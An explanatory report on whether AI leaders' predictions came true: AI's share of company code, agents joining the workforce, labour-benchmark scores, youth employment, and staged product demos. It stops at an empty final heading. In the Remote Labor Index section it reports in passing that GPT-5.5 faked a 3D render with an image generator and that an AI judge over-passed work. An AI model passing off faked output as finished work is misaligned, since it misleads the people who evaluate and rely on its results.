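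The prediction was bolder than it sounded, given how little code AI had been writing at Anthropic. *When AI builds itself*, published by the company, puts its model Claude's share of merged code in the low single digits, in percent, before February 2025, when Anthropic released a preview of its coding agent, Claude Code. Merged code is code accepted into a shared codebase, which excludes drafts and one-off scripts. Amodei made his prediction only weeks after that release, so Claude's share would have had to grow more than twentyfold to reach 90% by September. The early figure may be a little low, because engineers were then copying snippets from a chatbot, which is hard to trace afterwards.

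### Half of merged code in October 2025

Seven months after the prediction, Ryan Greenblatt assessed it in Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* He read the prediction charitably, as a claim about Anthropic alone, and estimated that AI was writing about 50% of the company's merged code. A minority of teams had reached 90%.

Greenblatt counted the kinds of code that Anthropic's employees sometimes write themselves, including code nobody would have bothered to write without AI, such as web pages for viewing the results of experiments. He left out code that AI systems produce during their training. He thought the share would be closer to 90% than to 50% if one-off scripts and other useful code that never gets merged also counted, but he didn't think most people had understood Amodei to be including such code.

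His estimate relied partly on private conversations with Anthropic employees, so outsiders could not check it. But it fits the figures Anthropic published later, which rise from almost nothing in early 2025 to more than 80% in May 2026.

Greenblatt also estimated the probability implied by Amodei's original claim. If Amodei expected AI to reach 90% in three to six months, his median was perhaps four and a half months, which implies about a 65% chance of it happening within six. A 65% forecast that fails has a Brier score of 0.42, compared with 0.25 for a 50% forecast. Greenblatt thought 9 to 15 months was more likely. He guessed that his own forecast would have beaten Amodei's by a little over one bit, meaning it would have given the actual outcome slightly more than twice the probability. He hadn't written such a forecast down beforehand, so he can't claim much credit for it.

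### Has any company passed 90%?

By January 2026, some prominent engineers had stopped writing code by hand. Nolan (2026) reports in *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100%* that Boris Cherny, who heads Claude Code, had not written any for more than two months. Cherny said AI wrote "pretty much 100%" of the code across the rest of Anthropic. A company spokesperson told Nolan the figure was 70% to 90%, and about 90% for Claude Code itself. The spokesperson's range is more credible, because Cherny runs the team that makes the tool and his colleagues are probably among its heaviest users.

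In May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the lines of code that Anthropic merged. Anthropic considers this figure conservative because its tracking misses some of Claude's work and the remaining lines include files that other software generated automatically. Accounting for these could raise Claude's share past 90%. For example, if Claude wrote 82% of merged lines and other software generated half of the rest, then Claude wrote 90% of the lines written by Claude or a person.

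Anthropic's leaders have publicly estimated that Claude writes 90% or more of the company's code, but their estimates include scripts and experimental code. They have not given a comparable figure for merged code. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports that Claude wrote roughly 90% of the Claude Code team's code in October 2026, the same share the spokesperson gave for that product in January. If one of the company's most enthusiastic teams has stayed at around 90%, the company as a whole may still be slightly below that.

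Anthropic is the best-documented candidate for the first company to have AI write more than 90% of its code, though its published figures aren't enough to show whether it has. A start-up with a few engineers who all use agents could easily have passed 90% earlier without outsiders noticing.

Google started later but has also moved quickly. AI generated 25% of its new code in October 2024, 50% by the autumn of 2025 and 75% by April 2026, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written*. Google's engineers review and approve this code. At the pace of those last few months, Google would have reached 90% by about August 2026, but the remaining code may well take longer, since people probably hand over the easiest work first. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* still cited the April figure in late October 2026.

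### The rest of the industry

Most companies were much further behind when Amodei spoke. Satya Nadella said in April 2025 that AI had written 20% to 30% of the code in some of Microsoft's projects, according to TechSpot's *Google says AI now generates 75% of its new code*. Nolan later reported this as about 30% of the code at Microsoft. She also cites a January 2026 study in *Science* that estimated AI had written about 29% of US programmers' Python functions on the code-hosting site GitHub. The share was lower in other countries.

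DX, which studies software developers' productivity, asked people at more than 500 organisations how much of their merged code they believed AI had written. The average was 27.4% in the first quarter of 2026 and 51.9% in the second, according to *AI-authored code has nearly doubled, but so has PR size* (2026). An increase this large in three months may partly reflect a change in who answered, since the second figure comes from a somewhat smaller group of just over 400 companies. DX treats the answers as estimates of how much work developers hand to AI, not counts of lines of code.

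JetBrains' *How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?* (2026) describes a survey of more than 15,000 professional developers between May and July 2026. In that survey, AI-generated code made up 47% of all new code, according to Cross (2026) in *AI-Generated Code Hits 47% of All New Code*.

Sonar, another software company, got a similar number for an earlier period. Its survey respondents estimated that AI had generated or significantly assisted 42% of the code they contributed in 2025. All of them already used AI at work, and even they expected that share to reach only 55% in 2026 and 65% in 2027.

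GitHub has data on what people and agents do, not just what they report. Its users propose changes to a codebase through *pull requests*, which other people can review before merging. *Octoverse* (2026), GitHub's annual review of activity on the site, reports that agents wrote the first draft of 17% of pull requests in March 2026 and more than 40% in September. The September total was 110 million, about six times the March total, according to EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026).

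Rojas (2026), in *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests*, calls using coding agents the default way of writing software on GitHub. That goes too far, since more than half of pull requests showed no sign of an agent, although GitHub can't detect every agent and calls its figure for them a minimum. The number of pull requests without a detected agent seems to have grown, from about 90 million in March to as many as 165 million in September. Agents' share rose because their pull requests grew even faster.

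| Period | Whose code | What counts | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before February 2025 | Anthropic | Merged lines by Claude | Low single digits |
| 2025 | Sonar's respondents | Code AI generated or significantly assisted | 42% |
| Autumn 2025 | Google | New code AI generated | 50% |
| October 2025 | Anthropic | Merged lines, Greenblatt's estimate | About 50% |
| January 2026 | Anthropic | Spokesperson's estimate | 70–90% |
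| January–March 2026 | Over 500 organisations | Merged code, developers' estimates | 27.4% |
| April 2026 | Google | New code AI generated | 75% |
| April–June 2026 | Over 400 companies | Code without major human rewrites, developers' estimates | 51.9% |
| May 2026 | Anthropic | Merged lines by Claude | More than 80% |
| May–July 2026 | JetBrains' respondents | Developers' estimates | 47% |
| September 2026 | GitHub's users | Pull requests that an agent drafted | More than 40% |

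### Why these figures can't be averaged

Adding up these percentages and dividing by their number would produce a meaningless figure, because they measure different things.

An agent may write five versions of a function before an engineer accepts one. AI's share of code is much higher if all five count than if only the merged version does. GitHub's percentage is based on how a pull request started, so it includes pull requests that an agent began even if an engineer rewrote most of the draft before merging.

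The word "assisted" can describe very different amounts of AI work. If a programmer writes a function and AI substantially reworks it, the programmer could count the whole function under Sonar's question. DX asks about code that AI generated without major human rewrites, so the same function might not count. According to TechSpot, Meta aimed to have agents assist with 55% of code changes in certain groups by the end of 2025. A team could meet that target while people still wrote most of the lines.

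AI's share of code can also differ depending on whether lines or pull requests are counted. An agent that opens 40% of pull requests could write well over 40% of the lines if its changes are larger. Rojas reports that 87% of agent-started pull requests on GitHub changed more than one file, compared with 79% of the others.

Finally, an average across developers or companies is not the share of all code, because some write much more than others. Suppose half of developers use AI for 95% of their code and the other half for 5%. The survey average would be 50%, but if the heavy users produced ten times as many lines as the others, AI would be writing 87% of the total. The surveys may therefore understate AI's share considerably. But even this rather extreme example falls short of 90%, so the surveys are still good evidence that the industry hadn't reached Amodei's figure by the middle of 2026.

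People also have reasons to misreport. DX warns that developers may exaggerate AI's share of their code if they think their employer judges them on how much they use AI, and may underestimate it when agents work without them. Many of the companies that publish these figures sell AI or tools for programmers.

### Why a share of code is not a speed

Even if AI writes 90% of the code, programmers don't necessarily get ten times as much done. In *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, an interview from early 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel pointed out that compilers, which translate what a programmer writes into instructions a computer can run, already write all the lines of software. Compilers save an enormous amount of work, but we can't tell how much from the fact that they produce 100% of those instructions.

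Amodei agreed and called 90% of lines a "very weak criterion", but maintained that his prediction had come true at Anthropic and some other companies. He distinguished AI writing 90% of lines from AI doing 90% of an engineer's tasks from start to finish, including testing and writing memos, and from a 90% fall in demand for engineers. At Davos that January, he had made the much stronger prediction that AI might do most or all of software engineering from start to finish within six to twelve months, or by January 2027 at the latest.

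Programmers also do much more than write code. If an engineer spends 40% of the week writing code and AI takes over 90% of that without using any of the engineer's time, the week's work takes 64% as long, making the engineer about 1.6 times as fast. Even if AI wrote all the code, the engineer would be only about 1.7 times as fast, because meetings, design and review would take as long as before.

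Review may even take longer, because the median pull request at the companies DX studied grew from 44 lines to 72 between July 2025 and June 2026. Anthropic has found that human review is a new bottleneck, and *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) found the same problem with agents across 718 firms.

AI's share can also rise because AI writes extra code, without replacing any that people used to write. Anthropic's typical engineer merged eight times as many lines a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If Claude wrote 80% of those lines, the remaining 20% would be 1.6 times the engineer's total daily output in 2024. Some of that remainder was generated automatically or written by Claude but not tracked, so people probably type less code than they used to. But most of the increase in Claude's share comes from code that would not otherwise have existed.

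Some of the extra code is useful. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The supervising engineer thought the work would have taken a person four years. Other code is much less useful, and Anthropic accepts that the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a March 2026 poll of 130 of its research staff, the median respondent estimated that AI let them produce about four times as much, and Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat smaller. Greenblatt had guessed in October 2025 that even if AI wrote 90% of code, engineers would be less than twice as productive. The models improved a lot between October and March, so both estimates could have been about right when they were made.

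### Verdicts at 6, 12 and 20 months

| Reading | September 2025 | March 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% of professional code everywhere | Missed | Not reached | Very probably not reached |
| 90% of merged code at Anthropic | Missed | Probably not reached | Unresolved, but close |
| 90% of all useful code at Anthropic, including scripts | Unclear | Probably reached | Reached, by its leaders' estimate |
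| 90% of code on some Anthropic teams | Probably reached | Reached | Reached |
| Essentially all code everywhere | Not yet due | Missed | Not reached |
| Essentially all merged code at Anthropic | Not yet due | Missed | Not shown |

The prediction that AI would write 90% of code across the industry was far from true at the deadline. Google was ahead of most of the industry and had reached only about 50%. Six months later, DX's average for the share of merged code written by AI was still below 30%.

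The most generous reading that still fits Amodei's words reasonably well is that AI would write 90% of the code merged at Anthropic, and that also hadn't happened at six months. AI Forecast Ledger marks the prediction as a miss. The reading that AI would write 90% of the code on some teams is too weak to be worth much, because a single group of enthusiasts could make it true.

Greenblatt's range of 9 to 15 months ended in June 2026, a few weeks after the month in which Anthropic reported more than 80%. He was right if excluding the automatically generated lines raises that share to 90%. Otherwise, even his slower estimate was slightly too fast.

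The prediction that AI would be writing essentially all code in twelve months failed on both readings, although Amodei had said only that this "may" happen. Two months after that deadline, Anthropic's figure was still consistent with people writing a tenth or more of its merged code.

Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, made a similar forecast around the same time as Amodei, but with a much longer deadline. In spring 2025 he expected AI to generate 95% of code within five years, according to TechSpot. If AI's share keeps growing even half as fast as it did in the first half of 2026, Scott's forecast will come true well before 2030.

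## Did AI agents join the workforce in 2025?

AI agents began doing real work in 2025, but mostly for programmers. Most other office jobs had nothing comparable by the end of the year, and most executives saw no effect on their firm's productivity. Agents improved a great deal during 2026. Economists still disagree about whether AI is costing young people jobs. The deadlines for the boldest predictions about office work have not yet passed.

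### What the leaders predicted

In *Reflections*, Altman wrote in January 2025 that "we may see the first AI agents 'join the workforce'" that year and "materially change the output of companies". He hedged the prediction with "may", and it is true only if both parts happened. In the sentence just before, he wrote much more firmly that OpenAI was "now confident" it knew how to build AGI, so readers could understandably have missed the hedge.

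Kevin Weil, OpenAI's CPO, was less careful at Davos that month. Axios' *2025 is the year of AI agents, OpenAI CPO says* (2025) quotes him as saying of chores such as filling out forms and getting restaurant reservations, "We're going to be able to do that, no question". He said agents would do this "soon", and he thought ChatGPT would start acting in the real world in 2025.

In January 2025, Mark Zuckerberg told the podcaster Joe Rogan that "probably in 2025" Meta and its rivals would have an AI that could "effectively be a sort of mid-level engineer" (Fortune, 2025). Later that month, he told investors that Meta would focus on building an agent with the abilities of "around a good mid-level engineer" (Fortune, 2025).

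Marc Benioff's target was the easiest to quantify. Salesforce's *Dreamforce 2024* quotes his vision "to empower one billion agents with Agentforce by the end of 2025". Agentforce is the company's product for building agents.

### What agents could do by the end of 2025

OpenAI released an agent called Operator two days after Weil spoke. It looked at web pages and clicked and typed as a person would. In the talk *From Chat to Action*, OpenAI engineer Panero describes it as a bridge between language models and real-world interfaces. In July, OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent, which it meant for jobs such as building a financial model or buying the ingredients for a dinner party.

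Few people kept using ChatGPT Agent. The Information reported that it peaked at 4 million paying weekly users, around its launch. That was about 11% of paying users but only 0.6% of all weekly ChatGPT users, and OpenAI had hoped for 10% of weekly users. Within a few months, the number had dropped below a million. OpenAI halved its forecast of 2025 revenue from agents, to $1.4 billion. A person who knew about the project said users didn't quite know what to do with a general-purpose agent in a browser.

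The agent was also unreliable. Newport describes it spending 14 minutes trying and failing to choose a value from a drop-down menu on a property website. A person could have finished the form in that time. Weil's claim therefore came true only in the sense that ChatGPT could sometimes do these chores.

Coding agents were far more useful. By October 2025 AI was writing about half of Anthropic's merged code. Programming suits agents because it is mostly text, divides into small pieces and gives quick feedback. An agent can run its code, see the error and try again. Aaron Levie, who runs the software company Box, told Axios that other office work is "10 times messier". An agent that drafts a contract can't run a test to find out whether a clause is wrong.

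Newport said of the predictions by Altman, Weil and Benioff that "none of that ended up happening". That is too harsh on Altman, who wrote only of the "first" agents joining the workforce. Newport himself calls coding agents impressively adept, and programmers are part of the workforce. His narrower point, that nobody produced equivalent tools for other kinds of work, is much more convincing.

There were a few exceptions. The consultancy McKinsey built an agent that monitors an email inbox for project proposals from potential clients. It cut review time from 20 days to two, although a person still checks its output, according to Coacci (2025), in *As workers fear for AI job cuts, Open AI co-founder says AI*.

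The same article quotes Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, who said in October 2025 that agents "just don't work" and that fixing their problems would take "about a decade". He used coding agents himself, but complained that agents couldn't operate computers well or remember what someone had told them, so a company couldn't treat one as an employee or an intern. His prediction also has a date, around 2035, and it could turn out to be too pessimistic, since agents have already become much better at operating computers.

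### The Remote Labor Index

The best test of whether agents could do paid work without help is the *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 240 freelance projects. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, developed it with the data company Scale AI. The researchers hired 358 freelancers through the platform Upwork and bought samples of their past work. Each project has a written brief, the files needed to do it and the freelancer's finished product. The projects include architectural plans, 3D models, animated advertisements and data analysis. Freelancers took a median of 11.5 hours per project (28.9 on average), and the median cost was $200 ($633 on average).

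An agent receives the brief and the files and does the whole project alone. Three human evaluators then compare its work with the freelancer's and decide by majority whether it passes. The agent passes if its work meets the brief at least as well as the freelancer's did and a reasonable client would accept it.

Manus, the best agent in October 2025, succeeded on six of 240 projects (2.5%), and ChatGPT Agent succeeded on three (1.25%). A Claude model released that November later scored 3.75%, so even the best agents of 2025 failed on more than 95% of the projects.

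Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* reports that about 46% of failed projects were poor quality, such as childlike drawings, and about 36% were incomplete, such as a video that stopped early. Some projects failed in more than one way. The successes were mostly in audio, image generation, report writing and finding data.

These scores probably understate what agents could do in the economy as a whole. The index leaves out back-end programming, where agents are strong, and it gives no credit when an agent leaves a project that a person could finish in ten minutes. But it leaves out work that involves talking to clients, which agents may find harder. Brand and Burnham (2026) point out in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that the index's projects are well defined and fairly self-contained, so even a high score would not mean that agents could take over whole professions.

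### Did companies' output change?

*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) surveyed almost 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. More than 80% reported that AI had no effect on their firm's employment or productivity over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise output by 0.8% and cut employment by 0.7% over the next three years.

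Coacci cites a finding by the research firm Gartner that half of the organisations that had expected to shrink their customer-service workforce significantly by 2027 were already abandoning those plans.

| Speaker | Claim for 2025 | Verdict at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Altman | The first agents join the workforce | Met in software, rare elsewhere |
| Altman | Agents materially change companies' output | Missed for most companies |
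| Weil | ChatGPT fills in forms and makes bookings | Partly met, but unreliable |
| Zuckerberg | AI is "a sort of mid-level engineer" | Close for writing code, missed for the whole job |
| Benioff | One billion agents | Almost certainly missed |

Altman's sentence as a whole was therefore wrong for 2025, unless a few software firms count as "companies". Weil's claim came closer to being true, but he deserves more criticism than Altman because he said "no question", whereas Altman said "may".

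Benioff's figure of a billion agents is hard to check because only Salesforce can say what counts as one of its agents. For scale, Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* estimates that the memory shipped for AI chips through 2027 could run 33 million to 171 million agents at once on the most advanced models. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, puts the upper bound at nearly 2 billion if all the agents use cheap models. A billion agents from one company in 2025 would have had to be very simple or idle most of the time.

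### How much better agents became in 2026

The best score on the Remote Labor Index rose more than sixfold in nine months. Anthropic's Fable 5 passed on 15.8% of projects in July 2026, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. (Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, gave the figure as 16.1%.)

| Agent | Score published | Projects passed | Equivalent out of 240 |
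|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Agent | October 2025 | 1.25% | 3 |
| Manus | October 2025 | 2.5% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Before July 2026 | 4.17% | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | July 2026 | 6.25% | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | July 2026 | 8.33% | 20 |
| Fable 5 | July 2026 | 15.8% | 38 |

If these projects are a random sample of similar work, Fable 5's true rate is probably between 12% and 21%, so the improvement is much too large to be luck. But the testers also gave the newer agents more help. Fable 5 had $150 of computing per project, compared with the original limit of $30, as well as up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a second agent to criticise its drafts. This fairly tests what agents could do in 2026, but it means better models account for only part of the rise.

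Using such an agent wouldn't necessarily save money either. If every attempt used the full $150 limit, each success would cost about $950 on average, compared with $633 for a freelancer. But many attempts cost less than the limit, and a client would save money by giving agents only work they do well. Someone would still have to check the results. For example, Fable 5's redesign of an engagement ring looked far better than earlier agents' attempts, but its prongs were crude on close inspection.

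Fable 5's successors would probably have scored higher, although the index has no published scores for them. Tests on other office work also show progress. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models tasks from their own workplace, such as graphic design and planning research projects. The best two averaged 65% in October. A month later, Epoch AI's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* reported a score of 82% for Fable 5.2. However, none of the six models it covered met the standard expected of employees on any task.

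### Who uses agents now

People who are not programmers now use agents too. Codex began as a coding tool, but OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) reports that the number of individual users who are not developers grew 137-fold between August 2025 and early June 2026, though it does not give the starting number. In May 2026, about 70% of sampled users asked Codex to do at least one task that would take a person more than an hour, and about 26% asked for one that would take more than eight hours.

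These figures measure what people asked for, such as a day's work, but not whether it was done well. A language model estimated the times, so OpenAI calls them directional rather than exact.

OpenAI's staff changed their habits even more. In August 2025 the average employee used Codex for less than 10% of their tokens, the small pieces of text that a model processes. By June 2026 Codex produced more than 85% of the average employee's output tokens, and even lawyers and recruiters had made it their main AI tool. Agents produce a lot of text while working through a task, so the token share overstates how much of the useful work they do. OpenAI's staff also have unusually easy access to agents, and other companies may take much longer to adopt them.

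By late 2026, the claim that AI agents would join the workforce had come true well beyond software. But there is still little evidence outside software that agents materially change companies' output.

### Are young people losing jobs?

In an August 2026 study, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen reported that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the American jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. The study's title begins *No Widespread Displacement*, so they see a problem for young people in particular occupations, not a general loss of work.

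French data show a similar pattern. The Banque de France's *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (October 2026) found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more since late 2022 in occupations exposed to AI, but that total headcount had not discernibly fallen. Employers may therefore be hiring fewer beginners while keeping the staff they have.

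Statistics Canada, by contrast, found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring, according to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026). Hiring of young Canadians also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, which suggests something else, such as a weak economy, explains at least part of the decline.

Agents are also unlikely to have caused the French decline, because it began in late 2022, when ChatGPT had just appeared and useful agents were more than two years away. Chatbots may have reduced the need for beginners, but interest rates were also rising sharply at the time, and employers often hire less when rates rise.

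SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) describes a study by Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang of about 2.3 million freelance contracts on Upwork between January 2021 and March 2026. Demand fell by about 7% in the categories most exposed to language models. Hourly rates also became a better predictor of who got hired, while qualifications and client ratings became less predictive. Agents could complete very few whole projects during those years, so much of the fall in demand probably came from clients using chatbots for parts of the work. AI has also created some demand. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, found larger budgets and more hours for AI-related projects.

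### The claims still open

Dario Amodei warned in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, told the Financial Times in February 2026 that within 12 to 18 months AI would fully automate most of the tasks of people who work at a computer, such as lawyers, accountants and project managers.

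| Speaker | Claim | Due | Data that would settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | Half of entry-level office jobs disappear | May 2030 at the latest | Payroll counts of young office workers, compared with young workers in less exposed jobs |
| Amodei | Unemployment reaches 10–20% | May 2030 at the latest | Official monthly unemployment figures, with evidence that AI was the cause |
| Suleyman | AI fully automates most office tasks | February to August 2027 | Human grading of AI's unaided work on a random sample of real tasks, and records of who still does them |

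Amodei repeated his jobs claim in January 2026 with a new five-year deadline, January 2031, but the original date still counts.

The 19% gap is well short of half, even if AI caused all of it. If the whole gap opened between ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and August 2026, it would reach about 38% by May 2030 at the same pace, and only for the most exposed jobs. For Amodei's claim to hold, the effect would have to speed up, which could happen if agents keep improving as they did in 2026.

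A recession could also push unemployment above 10% without AI contributing. One way to separate the causes is to count the layoffs that employers attribute to AI. Challenger, Gray & Christmas tracks these, and the Center for AI Safety's *The AI Wage Loss Dashboard Is Live* (2026) uses data on such cuts to estimate lost wages. But a company may blame AI for cuts it would have made anyway, and a company that stops hiring beginners has no layoffs to report. Payroll data are better evidence because they show declines in hiring.

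Suleyman's claim looks unlikely to come true on time, but the Remote Labor Index can't settle it, because the index scores whole projects and he was talking about tasks. If a project consisted of ten tasks and an agent had to get all of them right, an agent that succeeded at 83% of tasks, independently of one another, would complete only about 16% of projects, roughly Fable 5's score. This model is too simple, since it implies that agents should fail more often on longer projects, and the Center for AI Safety found that they were no less likely to pass on projects that had taken people longer. Still, a low score on projects is compatible with a high score on tasks, and Mazeika and colleagues cite research in which models came close to human performance on specific kinds of writing, web research and administration.

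People would have to do the grading. When the Center for AI Safety tried an AI judge on the index, the judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human evaluators passed 6.25%. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom instead of rendering its own 3D model, and a judge has to open the 3D model to notice.

Passing such a test might not be enough, because "fully automate" suggests that people would no longer be doing the tasks. A grader would need records from law firms, accountants and other offices showing whether people or AI did the work in August 2027.

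## What do staged demonstrations and overstated launches show?

A demonstration is also a claim with an implied date. A company that films its product doing something implies that the product can do it now, or will be able to at release if it isn't on sale yet. A demonstration has no "may" or "probably", so viewers reasonably take it as close to certain. A fair test is whether an outsider who uses the product on the implied date, under the conditions shown, will usually get the same result. Seven well-known demonstrations and announcements from 2016 to 2025 failed this test.

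### Videos that hid how they were made

In October 2016 Tesla released a video of a Model X driving on city streets and a highway, then parking. The video opened with a caption about the man behind the wheel: "He is not doing anything. The car is driving itself." Musk tweeted that there was "no human input at all", according to Fortune (2023).

More than six years later, the public learned how Tesla had made the video. In January 2023 Reuters reported testimony by Ashok Elluswamy, then director of Tesla's Autopilot software, in a lawsuit over a fatal crash. The video showed the car stopping at a red light and moving off at a green one, which Tesla's system could not do, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Video Promoting Self-Driving Was Staged, Engineer Testifies* (2023). Boing Boing (2023) reported that the car was following a predetermined route and that drivers had taken control at times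 during the making of the video.

Google's December 2023 video of its Gemini model seemed to show a live conversation in which the model commented on each new line as someone drew a duck. Google noted in the video's description that it had shortened the responses. But the company confirmed to the BBC that its staff had typed the prompts and given Gemini still frames from the footage (*Google admits AI viral video was edited to look better*).

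Google had explained much of this on its developer blog when it released the video. Chen (2023), in *How it's Made*, describes getting Gemini to recognise rock, paper, scissors by showing it photos of all three hand shapes together and adding "Hint: it's a game". For a trick with a ball and three cups, staff first gave the model two worked examples, but it still sometimes made mistakes when they swapped two empty cups.

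Sissie Hsiao, a Google vice president, called the video "completely real" because the prompts and responses were genuine (Robison, 2023, *Google VP Sissie Hsiao*). Genuine prompts and responses do not justify the video's impression of a live conversation. A model that can name a game from three photos and a hint might not recognize from moving video that a game has begun. Four months later, Gizmodo's *Google’s Gemini Demo* (2024) called the demonstration "still nowhere close to reality". In December 2024, a year after the video, Google gave developers a version that could respond to live audio and video.

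Both companies later described their videos as illustrations of what might be built. Elluswamy testified that Tesla's video was meant "to portray what was possible to build into the system", according to Xural's *Tesla’s 2016 video promoting self-driving technology was staged, company’s engineer testifies*. Oriol Vinyals, a research leader at Google, wrote that Gemini's video showed what such products "could look like", as quoted in Windows Central's *Fake Gemini hands-on video shows Google's sleight of hand*. Neither video was labelled that way, which weakens this defence. Musk reportedly told his staff that Tesla would present its video as showing what the car would be able to do in future, but The Drive points out that the opening caption is in the present tense.

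### Hidden human operators

In May 2018 Google played recordings of Duplex, a system that phones businesses to make bookings, talking to a hair salon and a restaurant. Leviathan and Matias (2018), in *Google Duplex*, wrote that a "fully automatic computer system" had made these calls. They added that Duplex completed "the majority of its tasks" alone and passed difficult cases to a human operator. But according to Gizmodo Australia, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, presented the service on stage as entirely automated.

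A year later Google told The New York Times that people started about 25% of Duplex's calls and stepped in on about 15% of the calls the AI started. The AI therefore handled about 64% of calls without human help (0.75 × 0.85), which fits the engineers' claim of a "majority" but not the stage presentation. In the newspaper's own tests, people completed three out of four successful bookings, according to Engadget's *Many Google Duplex calls are from real people instead of AI* (2019).

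Google released Duplex quickly, offering it in four places in November 2018 and in 43 states by the following March, according to *Google Duplex is Using Humans to Make Restaurant Reservations* (2019). But a service that needs people for a third of its calls needs more call-centre staff as it gains users, which makes it much more expensive than the demonstration suggested.

Tesla used human operators more extensively in October 2024, when its humanoid Optimus robots served drinks and chatted with guests at an event near Los Angeles. Employees controlled much of this remotely, which Tesla did not announce to the guests. Some guests worked it out that evening, and one operator admitted it when a guest asked. Building a robot that can hold a cup is an achievement, but the operators did the hardest part, understanding each request and deciding how to move. The event was therefore no evidence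 that Optimus could tend a bar by itself.

### Chosen examples and misdescribed results

The start-up Cognition launched its coding agent Devin in March 2024. *Introducing Devin, the first AI software engineer* (Wu, 2024) included videos of Devin fixing bugs, building a website and doing a paid job from the freelance platform Upwork. According to the post, Devin solved 13.86% of the real software problems in the SWE-bench benchmark, compared with 1.96% for the previous best system. This was a large improvement, but Devin still failed on about six problems out of seven.

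A month later, the software engineer Carl Brown compared the Upwork video with the job advertisement. The client had wanted instructions for running a program on Amazon's cloud service, and Devin had not produced them. Brown found some of its work "kind of impressive" but called the claim that viewers would watch Devin get paid "just a lie" (Tangermann, *The “First AI Software Engineer” Is Bungling the Vast Majority of Tasks*). Patrick Collison, who had early access, said the examples weren't just cherry-picked, according to LeadDev. He was not a neutral judge, since Cognition thanked him as a supporter in its launch post.

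The research lab Answer.AI then tried Devin on 20 tasks of its own. In *Thoughts On A Month With Devin*, Husain, Flath and Whitaker (2025) counted three successes, 14 failures and three inconclusive results. All five attempts to change an existing project failed, although Cognition had advertised Devin's ability to contribute to "mature production repositories". In one of those attempts, a team member spent several hours with Devin before giving up and writing the feature in about 90 minutes.

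Three successes in 20 is 15%, close to the benchmark score. The match is partly luck, because the two sets of tasks were different and, with so few tasks, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 38%. Still, Cognition's published score was a much better guide to the agent's performance than its videos. Even an unedited video can show a rare result, because a company whose agent succeeds 15% of the time has a 96% chance of getting at least one success to film if it tries 20 tasks.

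Devin has improved a lot. Cognition rated it "junior at execution" in a review 18 months after launch. By 2026 the company said Devin wrote 89% of its code, and its clients included Citi and Goldman Sachs, according to The Decoder (2026).

Kevin Weil, the OpenAI executive who had earlier predicted that ChatGPT would do real-world chores, wrongly described a real result in October 2025. He posted that the GPT-5 model had found solutions to ten previously unsolved problems from the hundreds left behind by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. The model had found papers in which mathematicians had already solved them. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that tracks the problems, explained that "open" on his site meant only that he didn't know of a solution. Weil deleted the post.

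Finding a forgotten proof is useful, because the paper containing it may describe the problem in quite different terms. But it is much easier than proving something new. AI systems did that for other Erdős problems within a few months, as part of a run of results in mathematics in 2026. Mathematicians corrected Weil within days because they could look up the papers themselves, whereas the evidence about Tesla's video was inside the company and came out only through a lawsuit.

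### A product that was not ready

The main problem with Apple's demonstration of a more personal Siri, its voice assistant, was timing. In June 2024 Apple showed Siri answering questions such as "When is Mom's flight landing?" by searching the user's messages and emails. The keynote was a pre-recorded video, according to Axios' *Meet "Apple Intelligence," the iPhone maker's flavor of AI* (2024). The main text of Apple's press release (2024) described what Siri "will be able to" do, but a photo caption read "Siri can now take hundreds of new actions". The first features were due that autumn and some others "over the course of the next year".

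Apple advertised the new Siri when it launched the iPhone 16 in September 2024. In March 2025 it delayed the features and withdrew the advertisements after running them for months, according to MacRumors' *Apple to Pay $250 Million to Settle Class Action* (2026). It announced a rebuilt version in June 2026 and released an unfinished public version (a beta) on 14 September (iClarified's *Apple Launches Siri AI Beta With Personal Context, Onscreen Awareness* (2026)). The beta came 27 months after the demonstration, although Apple had suggested a wait of about 12 months.

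The new Siri does seem to work. Christoffel (2026) was very satisfied after a month with a test version (*iOS 27’s new Siri delivers in every single way I’d hoped for*). The new Siri uses models trained with the help of Google's Gemini, according to Engadget's *iOS 27 with Siri AI will be available on September 14* (2026), so Apple's original plan may not have been enough. Apple's (2026) launch plan excluded iPhones in the European Union and all devices in China.

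### How courts and regulators have responded

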